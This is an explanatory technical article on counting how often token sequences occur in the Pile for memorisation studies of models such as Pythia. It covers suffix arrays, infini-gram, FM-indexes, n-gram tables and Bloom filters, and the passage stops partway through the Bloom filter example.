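# Counting how often a sequence appears in the Pile: exact and near-duplicate search

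## The Pile and why researchers count copies in it

The Pile is a public collection of mostly English text for training language models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gathered its contents between 1 June and 1 September 2020, according to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022). Its 22 component sources include a filtered sample of web pages, biomedical papers, books, code from GitHub, American court opinions, patents, the English Wikipedia, and smaller sets such as emails that federal investigators took from the energy company Enron. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues) gives the raw size as 825 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a billion bytes). Because the text is public, researchers studying a model trained on it can look up how often a given passage occurred there, which nobody outside the company can do for most commercial models.

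The Pile is larger than its raw material because its builders deliberately repeated some sources. They wanted the text they considered best, especially academic writing, to carry more weight in training, and they didn't want large sources to overwhelm small ones. So they assigned each source a number of "epochs", which is how many times a model goes through that source during one pass over the whole Pile.

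| Epochs | Sources | Raw size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pile-CC (web pages), GitHub | 322 GiB |
| 1.5 | Books3, FreeLaw, OpenSubtitles, BookCorpus2 | 171 GiB |
| 2 | PubMed Central, OpenWebText2, ArXiv, Stack Exchange, USPTO Backgrounds, PubMed Abstracts, DM Mathematics, Ubuntu IRC, EuroParl, HackerNews, YouTube Subtitles, PhilPapers, NIH ExPorter, Enron Emails | 314 GiB |
| 2.5 | Project Gutenberg | 11 GiB |
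| 3 | Wikipedia (English) | 6 GiB |

The Pile's creators drew documents at random, with the odds set by each source's number of epochs, until the output reached about 1,254 GiB. A Wikipedia article therefore appears in the Pile about three times, not counting quotations of it in other documents.

The repetition shows up clearly in measurements. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, computed a fingerprint of the full text of each of the Pile's 210.6 million documents and looked for fingerprints that occurred more than once. They found 139 million documents in 64.6 million groups of identical text, which leaves roughly 136 million distinct texts. They put this down to the deliberate oversampling, and the arithmetic bears them out: the sources with two or more epochs hold about 68 million documents between them, close to the number of groups. (The datasheet is confusing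 on this point. It gives 211 million documents as the "unweighted" total, but its own figures for the 22 sources add up to only 146 million. The larger number almost certainly describes the corpus after repetition.)

Some copies are there by accident. Gao and colleagues removed duplicate documents within Pile-CC and OpenWebText2, where the duplicate rates were 26% and 28%, but they lacked the computer memory to do the same across the whole Pile. A news story collected for both datasets could well have stayed in both.

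### The versions in use

"The Pile" can mean at least three different bodies of text, and a count from one of them need not hold for another.

The standard Pile includes repeated text. EleutherAI trained several families of models on it, of which Pythia matters most for studies of memorisation. Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) consists of two sets of eight models, with the same eight sizes in each set, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All the models in a set processed the same text in the same order. The team published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training, along with a script that reconstructs the exact contents of every training batch, so researchers can find out which text a model had processed by a given step.

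Only half of the Pythia models were trained on the standard Pile. For the other half, whose names end in "-deduped", the team first removed duplicate documents with MinHashLSH. This method reduces each document to a short signature, which a program uses to estimate how much two documents overlap. Overlap is the number of text fragments that appear in both documents divided by the number that appear in either. Pairs with an estimated overlap above 0.87 counted as duplicates. Deduplication reduced the corpus from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. Because the method compares whole documents, it doesn't remove a paragraph that recurs in two otherwise different articles.

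The third version exists because of a copyright dispute. The Eye, a file archive, hosted the original download. Gizmodo reported that The Eye took down the Books3 part after a request from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. A user's notice on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, later said that the whole Pile was no longer on The Eye's servers. The same user posted a substitute there, *Pile Uncopyrighted*, which leaves out Books3, BookCorpus2, OpenSubtitles, YouTube Subtitles and OpenWebText2. By the sizes Gao and colleagues list, the substitute keeps about 77% of the raw text, or 75% once the repetitions are counted. A sequence with a count of zero in the substitute could still appear any number of times in the books or in OpenWebText2, and the standard Pythia models trained on both.

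Despite its name, EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* is a separate corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text, and counts from it do not apply to Pythia.

### Tokens, n-grams and 32-extractability

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. A common word such as "cake" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "tokeniser" may be split into "token" and "iser". With the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Gao and colleagues measured about 0.29 tokens per byte across the Pile, or one token for every three to four characters of English. The rate varies a good deal by source, so a run of 32 tokens covers about 140 characters of web text but only about 40 characters of the mathematics exercises.

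An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If every word is one token, "the cake is a lie" contains three 3-grams: "the cake is", "cake is a" and "is a lie". Gao and colleagues counted all the 13-grams in their Common Crawl text, the source of Pile-CC, and found 40 billion different ones. The most frequent was a row of dashes, with 11 million occurrences. Stock phrases from forum software, such as "select the forum that you want to visit", occurred around 180,000 times. Much of the repeated text in a web corpus is formatting or boilerplate like this rather than quotations.

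Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) give the usual definition of memorisation for Pythia, one that a program can test, in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. A training sequence is k-extractable if the model, given k tokens of it and choosing the most probable token at every step, continues with the exact tokens that follow. In their example, the sentence "Their email address is me@alice.com" is 3-extractable if the model continues "Their email address" with "is me@alice.com" (taking words as tokens). For Pythia they set k at 32, so a sequence is 32-extractable if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly.

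They published a list of the sequences that passed, and later studies draw their memorised examples from it. To save computing time, the team tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token block of Pythia's training text, about 3% of the total. The list can therefore be complete only for the openings of blocks, although *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes it as containing all 32-extractable samples from the Pile. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, retested sequences from the list and could not reproduce the result for 10 to 20% of them. Only a small fraction of tokens came out differently, and they suspect tiny numerical differences between computers. This is plausible because one changed token out of 32 is enough for a sequence to fail.

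### Why copies matter

Interest in counting copies goes back to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), in which Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested how often models reproduce text from their training data. They sorted passages from the Pile into groups of 1,000 by number of copies, from 2 to about 900. They then gave GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI model family trained on the Pile, all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether the model produced those 50 exactly. The success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of the passages that had 100 copies.

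In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models generate text without prompts and searched it for passages from the training data. A passage that appeared ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. The ratio would have been ten if the models had reproduced passages in proportion to their frequency in the training data. The models were trained on two other web corpora, OpenWebText and C4, so the figure does not carry over directly to the Pile, but models trained on the Pile also reproduce a passage more often when it has more copies.

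Much-copied text, such as licences and website menus, is often predictable, so a model might complete it without having memorised it. Carlini and colleagues tested for this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, so predictability accounts for a small part of the effect. It also affected the results for T5, a model family that learns by filling gaps in text. Passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier for T5 to reproduce than passages with 159 to 196, and the team found that the first group consisted mainly of blank space.

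Experiments that control the number of copies avoid the problem. For the *Hubble* (2025) models, researchers inserted chosen passages into the training data a known number of times. In one test they inserted one of two paraphrases of a sentence, and with as few as four copies the models began to assign the inserted version a higher probability than the other. This is a much weaker sign of memory than word-for-word recitation. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and extractable memorisation the most widely corroborated result in this literature, and nothing in the older Pile studies contradicts it.

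### The task, and what exactly to count

To study what happens inside a model when it recites, a researcher would naturally compare some internal measurement between memorised sequences and sequences the model does not recite. But if the memorised sequences average 200 copies and the others one or two, any difference may be due to frequency rather than recitation. The researcher therefore wants the two groups to be equally rare, which requires a count for every candidate, memorised or not. Eichin and colleagues, for example, divide both their memorised and their control sequences at five copies. Small counting errors matter at such a low threshold. In the standard Pile, a sentence that occurs in two Wikipedia articles has about six copies, because the weighting repeats each article about three times.

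The exact count has a simple definition. Write the corpus as a row of N tokens, C[1] to C[N], and the sequence as L tokens, S[1] to S[L]. Then

exact count of S = the number of positions i, from 1 to N − L + 1, at which the tokens C[i], C[i+1], …, C[i+L−1] equal S[1], S[2], …, S[L] in order.

In the toy corpus "the cake is a lie and the cake is a pie", the sequence "the cake is a" starts at positions 1 and 7, so its count is 2. Matches may overlap, so if each dash is a token, a row of ten dashes contains the sequence of three dashes eight times. This is one reason rows of punctuation have very high counts.

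Two other quantities often pass for the exact count:

- The number of containing documents is the number of documents with at least one match, however many matches each of them holds.
- Exposure is the number of times the model processed the sequence in training.

If a sentence occurs twice in one Wikipedia article and nowhere else, and the standard Pile holds three copies of that article, the exact count is 6 and the number of containing documents is 3. A standard Pythia model's exposure may be 6 or less, because training stopped after 300 billion of the 334 billion tokens, leaving out about a tenth of the corpus. If deduplication leaves one copy of the article, the exact count drops to 2 and the number of containing documents to 1. The "-deduped" models went through their smaller corpus nearly one and a half times, so their exposure is 2 or 4, depending on whether the second pass reached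 the article. The sentence can also be split between two blocks of 2,048 tokens, and the model then never processes that occurrence in one piece. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers studying how training data affects Pythia to take their counts from the project's own data loaders, the programs that feed text to the model during training.

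## Counting exact matches with a suffix array

A direct way to count exact matches is to compare the sequence with the text at every position in the corpus. This would work for a single sequence, but a study of memorisation needs counts for thousands of candidates, and each query would require another pass over 800 GB of text. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a suffix array, as do all the tools in this section. A suffix array lists the positions in the corpus in an order that puts all copies of any sequence next to each other. Udi Manber and Gene Myers described the structure in 1993.

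### Sorting the suffixes

A suffix is the stretch of text from some position to the end, so a text of N tokens has N suffixes. *Suffix Rank* (Barsky, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) points out that every sequence in a text is the beginning of some suffix. The number of copies of a sequence is therefore the number of suffixes that begin with it, and sorting the suffixes alphabetically puts those suffixes next to each other.

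Take a corpus of two documents, "the cake is a lie" and "the cake is the cake", in which every word is one token. The program first joins them into a single row, with a separator (here #) after each document:

the cake is a lie # the cake is the cake #

This row has 12 positions. No query contains the separator #, so no match can run from one document into the next. Without the separator, the sequence "lie the" would have a count of 1 even though neither document contains it.

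The program then sorts the 12 suffixes, with # ahead of all the words:

| Rank | Starting position | The suffix begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | # |
| 2 | 6 | # the cake is … |
| 3 | 4 | a lie # … |
| 4 | 11 | cake # |
| 5 | 2 | cake is a … |
| 6 | 8 | cake is the … |
| 7 | 3 | is a lie … |
| 8 | 9 | is the cake … |
| 9 | 5 | lie # the … |
| 10 | 10 | the cake # |
| 11 | 1 | the cake is a … |
| 12 | 7 | the cake is the … |

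The middle column is the suffix array. The program stores only these numbers and looks up the text whenever it needs to compare suffixes. Real tools compare token IDs rather than spelling. Any fixed order works, as long as the search uses the same one.

### Two binary searches

To count a query of L tokens, the program looks for two ranks. The first, lo, is the lowest rank at which the first L tokens of the suffix equal the query or come after it in the order. The second, hi, is the lowest rank at which they come after it. Then

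exact count = hi − lo.

Each rank takes one binary search: look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the boundary, and repeat. For the query "cake is", the search for lo goes like this:

1. Rank 7 begins "is a", which comes after "cake is", so lo is at most 7.
2. Rank 4 begins "cake #", which comes before it, so lo is at least 5.
3. Rank 6 begins "cake is", so lo is at most 6.
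4. Rank 5 also begins "cake is", so lo is 5.

The search for hi checks ranks 7 and 4, with the same results, and then rank 6, where the match means that hi must be higher. So hi is 7, and the count is 7 − 5 = 2. The entries at ranks 5 and 6 also give the positions where the phrase occurs, 2 and 8. For an absent phrase, such as "cake was", both searches end at the same rank (7 again), so the count is zero.

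Each look halves the range left to search, so a search of a corpus of N tokens takes about log₂ N looks. The standard Pile has 383 billion tokens under the Llama 2 tokeniser from Meta, so a search takes about 39 looks, and doubling the corpus would add one more. *Cascade* (Khan, 2026), a paper on building suffix arrays with graphics processors, reports 33 to 38 looks per boundary on corpora of 8 to 238 billion tokens.

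The literature gives two formulas for the total search time. In a plain implementation, each step of the search can compare up to L tokens, so the time is O(L log N), meaning that it grows no faster than L times log N. A more elaborate implementation also stores how many opening tokens certain suffixes share, so that the search never compares the same opening tokens twice, and this reduces the time to O(L + log N). In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) give the second formula for suffix arrays in general and the first for their own search engine. For a 64-token sequence in the Pile, finding each boundary takes roughly 2,500 token comparisons with the plain implementation and 100 with the more elaborate one.

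A computer gets through either number almost instantly. Most of that time goes to fetching data, because each look requires two reads at unpredictable places, one in the suffix array and one in the text. Computers fetch memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, or 2,048 tokens at two bytes each, so the read that brings in the first token of a suffix usually brings in the next 63 as well. Many looks need only the first token or two, because the suffix already differs from the query there. A long query therefore takes little longer than a short one. On a copy of the Pile with 360 billion tokens, Liu and colleagues measured an average of 13 milliseconds for queries of 2 or 100 tokens and 14 for queries of 1,000. On RedPajama, a web-based corpus nearly four times as large, queries of those lengths took 19 to 20 milliseconds.

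### Infini-gram

Infini-gram, the search engine that produced these timings, is the main public tool for exact counts in the Pile. Its index consists mostly of two files. One stores the corpus as a sequence of two-byte token IDs, with the largest two-byte value reserved to separate documents. The other is the suffix array, which stores a five-byte pointer for each token. The index therefore takes 7N bytes for N tokens, or 2.7 trillion bytes (2.4 TiB) for the Pile's 383.3 billion tokens. Infini-gram's *Python Package* page lists the actual index at 2.5 TiB.

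Few computers have that much memory, so both files stay on a solid-state disk and the program reads only the parts it needs. The timings above come from a machine with eight processor cores and no graphics processor. Liu and colleagues reached those speeds partly by running the two binary searches at the same time, which roughly halves the wait, and partly by telling the operating system in advance which parts of the files the search will probably need. They credit this pre-fetching with a fivefold speedup. The benefit seems to depend on the workload, though, because when Khan ran many queries in parallel, one per core, pre-fetching slowed infini-gram down on all seven corpora tested.

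A large corpus can be split into shards, each with its own suffix array. The engine searches every shard and adds up the counts, which misses no matches as long as the splits fall between documents. Counts from two indexes made with the same tokeniser can also be subtracted. For example, subtracting a sequence's count in the Pile's Wikipedia documents from its count in the whole Pile gives the number of copies outside Wikipedia.

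The documentation gives a small real example, a search for "natural language processing" in the Pile's validation set, which contains about 394 million tokens held back from training. The Llama 2 tokeniser turns the phrase into the three numbers 5613, 4086 and 9068. The matching block of the suffix array runs from rank 365,362,993 up to but not including rank 365,363,069, so the count is 76.

To find the document for each rank in the block, the engine follows the rank's pointer into the text, then uses a separate list of document boundaries to identify which document contains that position. Without the list, it would have to read outwards until it met a separator, and some documents are 20 million tokens long. Reading the matches is worthwhile when choosing control sequences, because the surrounding text shows whether they are quotations, website menus or repeated copies of one article. A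 document with two matches comes up twice, so each document must be counted only once to get the number of documents that contain the sequence.

Occasional queries don't require downloading the index. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page describes a free service that accepts a sequence, as text or token numbers, and returns its count. It finds only matches that begin and end at token boundaries. Its Pile index has as many documents as Elazar and colleagues counted, so it covers the standard Pile, including the deliberate repetition. At 13 milliseconds each, 100,000 candidate sequences would take about 22 minutes one after another, plus network delays. Downloading a local copy costs about nine cents per gigabyte in Amazon transfer fees, or about $240 in total.

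Counts of a single sequence are always exact. Infini-gram can also count places where two phrases occur near each other, within 100 tokens by default. If either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines only a sample of them and estimates the count. With default settings, the estimate for "this" near "that" in the validation set was 982,128, about twice the exact figure of 480,107. Because the error can be this large, it's worth checking the output field that marks such results as approximate.

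Researchers can index other versions of the Pile themselves. Infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets* page uses the Pile's training set as its example, split into two shards on a machine with 64 cores and 512 GiB of memory. It needs two shards because the tokens of each shard should fill no more than 80% of memory, and the Pile's tokens take up 767 GB at two bytes each. Besides the index itself, the program needs about 12N/S bytes of disk for temporary files, where N is the number of tokens and S is the number of shards, which is another 2.3 TB in this example.

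### Tokengrams

Infini-gram's public index of the Pile's training set uses Llama 2's tokeniser, but Pythia uses a different one. The indexing program supports the tokenisers of GPT-2, Llama 2 and OLMo (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI), so using another means editing its code. For studies of Pythia, it may be simpler to start from text already tokenised with Pythia's tokeniser.

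A smaller library, tokengrams, does this. It builds a suffix array directly from a file of token numbers, two or four bytes each, and can then count a sequence, check whether it occurs at all, or list its positions. It can also report how often each possible token follows the sequence, which helps to check whether the model could have learned only one continuation from the corpus. The example on PyPI's *Tokengrams* page uses EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, a download of the standard Pile in Pythia's tokens, split into about twenty 30 GB files. At two bytes per token, the files hold roughly as many tokens as a Pythia model processed in training, so their counts are probably closer to how often the model saw a sequence than counts from infini-gram's index.

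The files need separate indexes because many systems crash when a program tries to map a very large table into memory (the documentation mentions 40 billion tokens). Tokengrams can search these indexes together, as infini-gram does with its shards. The library has no prebuilt index of the Pile to download, and its documentation gives no timings for a corpus of that size, so researchers have to allow time for building the indexes as well as searching them.

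### Finding sequences with a given count

Sometimes a researcher needs to find sequences that appear a given number of times. Carlini and colleagues had to do this to fill their groups of passages. A random sample from the Pile would have included hardly any passages with many copies, because high counts are rare and even 50,000 sequences make up at most 0.02% of the corpus.

They divided the range of counts into buckets instead. Each bucket's upper limit is 2^(1/4) times its lower limit, or about 19% higher, so one bucket covers roughly 6 to 8 copies and another 724 to 861. For every length from 50 to 500 tokens, in steps of 50, they drew 1,000 random sequences from each bucket, stopping at the first bucket with fewer than 1,000. This gave them around 500,000 sequences.

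To fill a bucket with limits p and q, their program goes down the suffix array and compares three entries at a time: rank j, rank j + p and rank j + q. For sequences of k tokens, it looks for a rank j that meets two conditions:

- The suffixes at ranks j and j + p begin with the same k tokens.
- The suffix at rank j + q begins with different ones.

The comparison works because the suffixes are sorted. If two suffixes begin with the same k tokens, so does every suffix between them. A match at rank j + p therefore means all p + 1 entries from j to j + p begin with the sequence, so it occurs at least p + 1 times. A mismatch at rank j + q means the block of matches has ended by then, so there are at most q copies from rank j onwards.

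There could still be copies before rank j. In the toy corpus, "cake" occupies ranks 4, 5 and 6. With p = 1 and q = 2, a program that starts at rank 5 finds a match at rank 6 and a mismatch at rank 7, so it would count "cake" as having at most two copies when it has three. The upper limit holds only if j is the first entry of its block, which the program can check by comparing it with rank j − 1. The paper's description doesn't include this check. If the program also lacked it, some heavily copied sequences were put in buckets for rare ones, because every block with more than q entries would pass the test at q − p of those entries.

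This mistake would not undermine the paper's main finding that models reproduce much-copied text more often. Stray frequent sequences would raise the success rate in the low buckets, making the trend look weaker than it is. The mistake would be more serious for a study that needs rare sequences, since it could fill the "rare" group with licences and cookie notices. Counting every sequence again before using it would fix this, and takes only two binary searches per sequence.

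### What building the index costs

Searching a suffix array is fast because the suffixes have already been sorted. Sorting them as if they were unrelated texts would mean comparing some of the same passages repeatedly. Better algorithms use the overlap between suffixes and can finish in time proportional to the length of the text. The main difficulty is memory. Barsky and colleagues explain that the positions of two suffixes are not enough to compare them, so the program must keep going back to scattered places in the text. This is tolerable when the text is in memory but far too slow when it is on disk.

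Carlini and colleagues built their suffix array with code from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). Lee and colleagues wrote the code to remove repeated passages from training sets. Since copies are next to each other in a suffix array, a program can find every repeat by comparing each entry with the next. Lee and colleagues looked for repeats of at least 50 tokens. They had found that matches shorter than 10 tokens are common, but none of the 25-token matches they inspected was a coincidence, so they doubled 25 to be safe. In the web corpus C4, which its creators had already deduplicated, 7.18% of the tokens belonged to such a repeat. One 61-word sentence about wedding design occurred 61,036 times.

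The code splits the corpus into parts, sorts the suffixes of each part in parallel on many processor cores, and merges the results. Each part overlaps the next by more than the length of the longest repeat, so that suffixes near the cut still sort correctly. The suffix array for C4 took just under 12 hours to build on a machine with 96 cores and 768 GB of memory, and filled 1.5 TB of disk. The array can stay on disk during construction, but the text has to fit in memory.

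Liu and colleagues adapted this code for infini-gram and made it faster. They indexed the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama in about 48 hours on a machine with 128 processors and 1 TiB of memory.

Graphics processors (GPUs) sort much faster than ordinary processors but have far less memory. The deduplicated Pile takes up 477 GB at two bytes per token, while the GPU that Khan used has 96 GB. Cascade, from October 2026, gets around this limit by sorting the suffixes in groups. It first samples the corpus to divide the suffixes by their opening tokens, like a card catalogue divided into A to C, D to F and so on. Each group fills its own stretch of the final suffix array, so the GPU can sort one group at a time without merging the results.

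Within a group, Cascade uses prefix doubling, which starts with a rough order and refines it in rounds. Suppose a program has sorted the toy corpus by the first two tokens of each suffix. Positions 1, 7 and 10 are tied because all three begin "the cake". To compare four tokens, the program can use the order it already has for the suffixes that start two places further on, without reading more text. Those are positions 3 ("is a"), 9 ("is the") and 12 (#). Their order is 12, 3, 9, so the tied suffixes go in the order 10, 1, 7, as in the table. Each round doubles the number of tokens compared, so even very long repeats need only a few more rounds. This is harder at scale because the rank needed to place a suffix may belong to another group. Earlier GPU programs kept all the ranks in one huge table. Cascade sends each rank directly to the group that will use it next, and lets the messages spill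 into ordinary memory or onto disk.

| Program | Hardware | C4 | Deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-substring code (2021) | 96 cores, 768 GB of memory | under 12 hours | no figure |
| Infini-gram | 128 cores, 1 TB of memory | 104 minutes | 134 minutes |
| Cascade | the same machine, with one GPU | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Only the last two rows can be compared fairly, because they come from the same server and the first comes from a different machine. Across seven corpora, Cascade was 3.0 to 8.2 times as fast as infini-gram's indexing program. The largest gain was on source code from GitHub, where long repeats slow infini-gram down. Cascade also built suffix arrays 6.3 to 11.4 times as fast as libsais, a widely used CPU library that ran out of memory on both C4 and the Pile.

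Cascade also speeds up queries. It keeps the first tokens of every 32nd suffix (every 128th for the Pile) in the GPU's memory, which narrows most searches to a short stretch of the suffix array. In large batches of queries, its median speed was 10.8 to 32.6 times infini-gram's, depending on the corpus and where the index was stored. The speedup hardly matters for a study with 100,000 candidates, but it would matter for one that counted every sequence in a model's output.

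Khan also notes that when infini-gram's indexing program merges sorted parts, it compares at most the first 50,000 tokens of two suffixes, so suffixes that match for longer can end up in the wrong order. All seven corpora contain such repeats, and the longest in the deduplicated Pile is 2.2 million tokens. The shortcut is harmless for memorisation studies, because two suffixes that agree on their first 50,000 tokens also agree on their first 100, and a 100-token query finds the same block in either order. In Khan's tests, with queries of up to 1,000 tokens, the two programs returned identical counts in every batch.

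## Compressed indexes, n-gram tables and hash filters

Infini-gram's index of the Pile is about twice the size of the text. Several other structures need less space. Some return an exact count, but others show only whether the sequence appears or how many documents contain it.

### The FM-index

The FM-index, which Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini described in 2000, returns the same exact counts as a suffix array. It relies on the Burrows-Wheeler transform, a reordering of the text that Michael Burrows and David Wheeler published in 1994. A program builds the transform by sorting all the suffixes, as for a suffix array, and writing down the token just before each one.

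Here is the transform of the toy corpus "the cake is a lie # the cake is the cake #". No token precedes the suffix that starts at position 1, so the program uses the last token of the row, #.

| Rank | The suffix begins | Token before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | cake |
| 2 | # the cake is … | lie |
| 3 | a lie # … | is |
| 4 | cake # | the |
| 5 | cake is a … | the |
| 6 | cake is the … | the |
| 7 | is a lie … | cake |
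| 8 | is the cake … | cake |
| 9 | lie # the … | a |
| 10 | the cake # | is |
| 11 | the cake is a … | # |
| 12 | the cake is the … | # |

The last column, read downwards, is the transform. It contains the same tokens as the corpus, and a program can recover the original order from it. Copies of a token tend to be next to each other, because suffixes that begin alike often follow the same token. For example, all three suffixes that begin with "cake" follow "the".

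Searching works because copies of a token appear in the transform in the same order as the suffixes that begin with that token. The first "is" in the last column, at rank 3, starts "is a lie" (rank 7), and the second, at rank 10, starts "is the cake" (rank 8). The orders match because suffixes that begin with the same token are sorted by what follows it, and the transform also orders its tokens by what follows them.

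### Backward search

To count a phrase, the program starts with its last token and adds the others in front, one at a time. At each step it keeps the interval of ranks whose suffixes begin with the part of the phrase it has so far. If the interval runs from rank a to rank b, adding the token t in front gives a new interval:

new first rank = B(t) + (copies of t in the transform before rank a) + 1

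new last rank = B(t) + (copies of t in the transform up to and including rank b)

B(t) is the number of tokens in the corpus that sort before t. The search for "is the cake" starts with the full interval, 1 to 12, and goes like this:

| Phrase so far | B(t) | Copies before the old interval | Copies up to its end | New interval | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 to 6 | 3 |
| the cake | 9 | 0 | 3 | 10 to 12 | 3 |
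| is the cake | 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 to 8 | 1 |

So "is the cake" occurs once. For "lie the cake", the last step gives an interval from 10 to 9, which is empty, so the count is zero.

These steps need only the values of B and a quick way to count the copies of a token up to a given rank, so the program doesn't use the text or the suffix array. To make counting quick, the index stores the transform as a wavelet tree, which repeatedly splits the set of symbols into two groups and records each choice with one bit per symbol. Common symbols need fewer splits and therefore fewer bits.

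### Infini-gram mini

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an FM-index of the Pile's training set that takes up 0.588 TB for 1.308 TB of text, or 45% of the original size. To save space, the index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, which it uses to locate matches, and doesn't store the text separately. The compressed transform takes about 2.1 bits per byte of text. Xu and colleagues attribute this to short codes for common symbols, but with such codes alone English text usually needs more than four bits per character, so the clustering of copies in the transform probably helps too.

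The paper gives the index size as 7% of an ordinary suffix array index, but that comparison assumes one suffix array entry per byte, while infini-gram has one per token. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a dissertation with later figures for the same system, reports a twelvefold reduction in size relative to infini-gram. For the Pile, the published sizes of the two indexes show a reduction of less than fivefold.

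Smaller indexes make it practical to search much larger corpora. By the time of the dissertation, the system had indexed 83 TB of text in 36.9 TB of storage, including seven Common Crawl snapshots from 2025. Indexing the Pile took 1.3 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors and 2 TiB of memory.

The main disadvantage is speed. Backward search needs a step for every byte of the query, and each step depends on the one before and reads from scattered places on disk. On the Pile, Xu and colleagues measured average query times of 0.11 seconds for 10 bytes, 0.70 seconds for 100 bytes and 4.8 seconds for 1,000 bytes. At these rates, counting a run of 32 tokens of web text, about 140 characters, would take around 0.9 seconds. Counting 100,000 such sequences one after another would take about 26 hours, compared with 22 minutes for infini-gram on a different machine.

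Reading the matches is slow too. To locate one, the program steps backwards through the text until it reaches a stored suffix array entry, then rebuilds the surrounding text character by character. A passage of 3,000 characters takes 1.9 seconds. Infini-gram mini therefore suits a researcher who has a few thousand candidates and little disk space.

### Koala

An earlier public index, Koala, also uses an FM-index. Vu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, indexed the public part of the training data for OPT, a model family from Meta. Their collection includes eight components of the Pile: Pile-CC, USPTO Backgrounds, Project Gutenberg, OpenWebText2, OpenSubtitles, Wikipedia, DM Mathematics and HackerNews. It also includes BookCorpus, news articles and Reddit posts. (Xu and colleagues write that earlier work had applied the FM-index only to a 13.4 GB dataset of natural language, but Koala covered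 about 675 GB.)

Koala returns a separate count for each corpus. The counts are exact for the text it indexed, but that text differs from the standard Pile. Before indexing, Vu and colleagues normalised the punctuation and removed near-identical documents with MinHash, which helped to reduce the eight Pile components from 365 GB to 233 GB. Koala's counts are therefore likely to be too low for a standard Pythia model, and they exclude GitHub, PubMed Central and the other Pile components it did not index.

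### Tables of n-grams

A more traditional method is to count every n-gram of one length in advance and store the counts in a table. Looking up a 5-gram's exact count then takes a single step. These tables rarely cover n-grams longer than five tokens because they become too large. Liu and colleagues calculate that a table of all the 5-grams in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 TB. Infini-gram's index of a corpus that size takes up 10 TB and works for n-grams of every length.

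Repetition keeps a table of short n-grams small, since "in the" needs only one entry however often it occurs. Longer n-grams repeat much less, so nearly every position in the corpus adds a new entry, and each entry is longer. If almost every position in the deduplicated Pile begins a different 32-gram, a table of them would need about 13 TB for the sequences alone, at two bytes per token. Sequences of 50 tokens would need another table. To save space, older tables often kept only the frequent n-grams, so they can't distinguish a sequence that appears once from one that never appears.

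A table can also save space by storing a short code for each n-gram instead of the n-gram itself. The code comes from a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Elazar and colleagues used such a table to find the most common 10-grams in the Pile. Two different n-grams sometimes get the same code, and the table then adds their counts together. A larger table makes this less likely.

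A researcher could try to estimate the count of a long sequence from the counts of its short n-grams. Every copy of the sequence contains a copy of each of its n-grams, so

count of the sequence ≤ the smallest count among its n-grams.

The true count can be lower, because the n-grams may occur in different places. In the toy corpus, "is the" occurs once, "the cake" three times and "cake is" twice. The smallest 2-gram count for "is the cake is" is therefore 1, but the whole phrase never occurs.

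Koala's counts for Pile-CC show how the limit changes with longer n-grams. The phrase here is "plastic bags floating in the ocean", an answer from a school science test:

| Length | Rarest n-gram of that length | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | floating | 303,836 |
| 2 | bags floating | 77 |
| 3 | bags floating in | 27 |
| 4 | plastic bags floating in | 16 |
| 5 | bags floating in the ocean | 4 |
| 6 | the whole phrase | 4 |

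The 5-grams give the right answer, but each one covers five of the phrase's six words. For a sequence of 32 tokens, the upper limit they give could be far too high. A low limit is still useful. If one 5-gram in a candidate occurs three times, the candidate has at most three copies, which is below a threshold of five. But if the smallest count is 500, the candidate could still be unique.

Another structure avoids the fixed length by storing the corpus as a graph in which every sequence is a path and repeated stretches share parts of their paths. Merrill, Smith and Elazar built one for the standard Pile, using Pythia's tokeniser, in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024). It returns counts for sequences of any length, in the same tokens that Pythia processed. Xu and colleagues put its size at 29 times the text, which for the Pile is about 38 TB. Merrill and colleagues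 split it into 30 parts, each on a separate cloud machine.

### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is far smaller because it records only which items someone has added to it. It consists of a long row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions. With three hash functions and 20 bits, it might work like this:

1. To add "the cake is", the program computes three positions, say 3, 8 and 17, and sets those bits to 1.
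2. To add "cake is a", it gets positions 5, 8 and 12. Bit 8 is already 1 and stays 1.
3. To look up "is a pie", it gets 5, 9 and 17. Bit 9 is 0, so the phrase is certainly not in the filter.
4. To look up "a pie and", it gets 3, 5 and 12. All three bits are 1, so the answer is yes, although the program never added this phrase.

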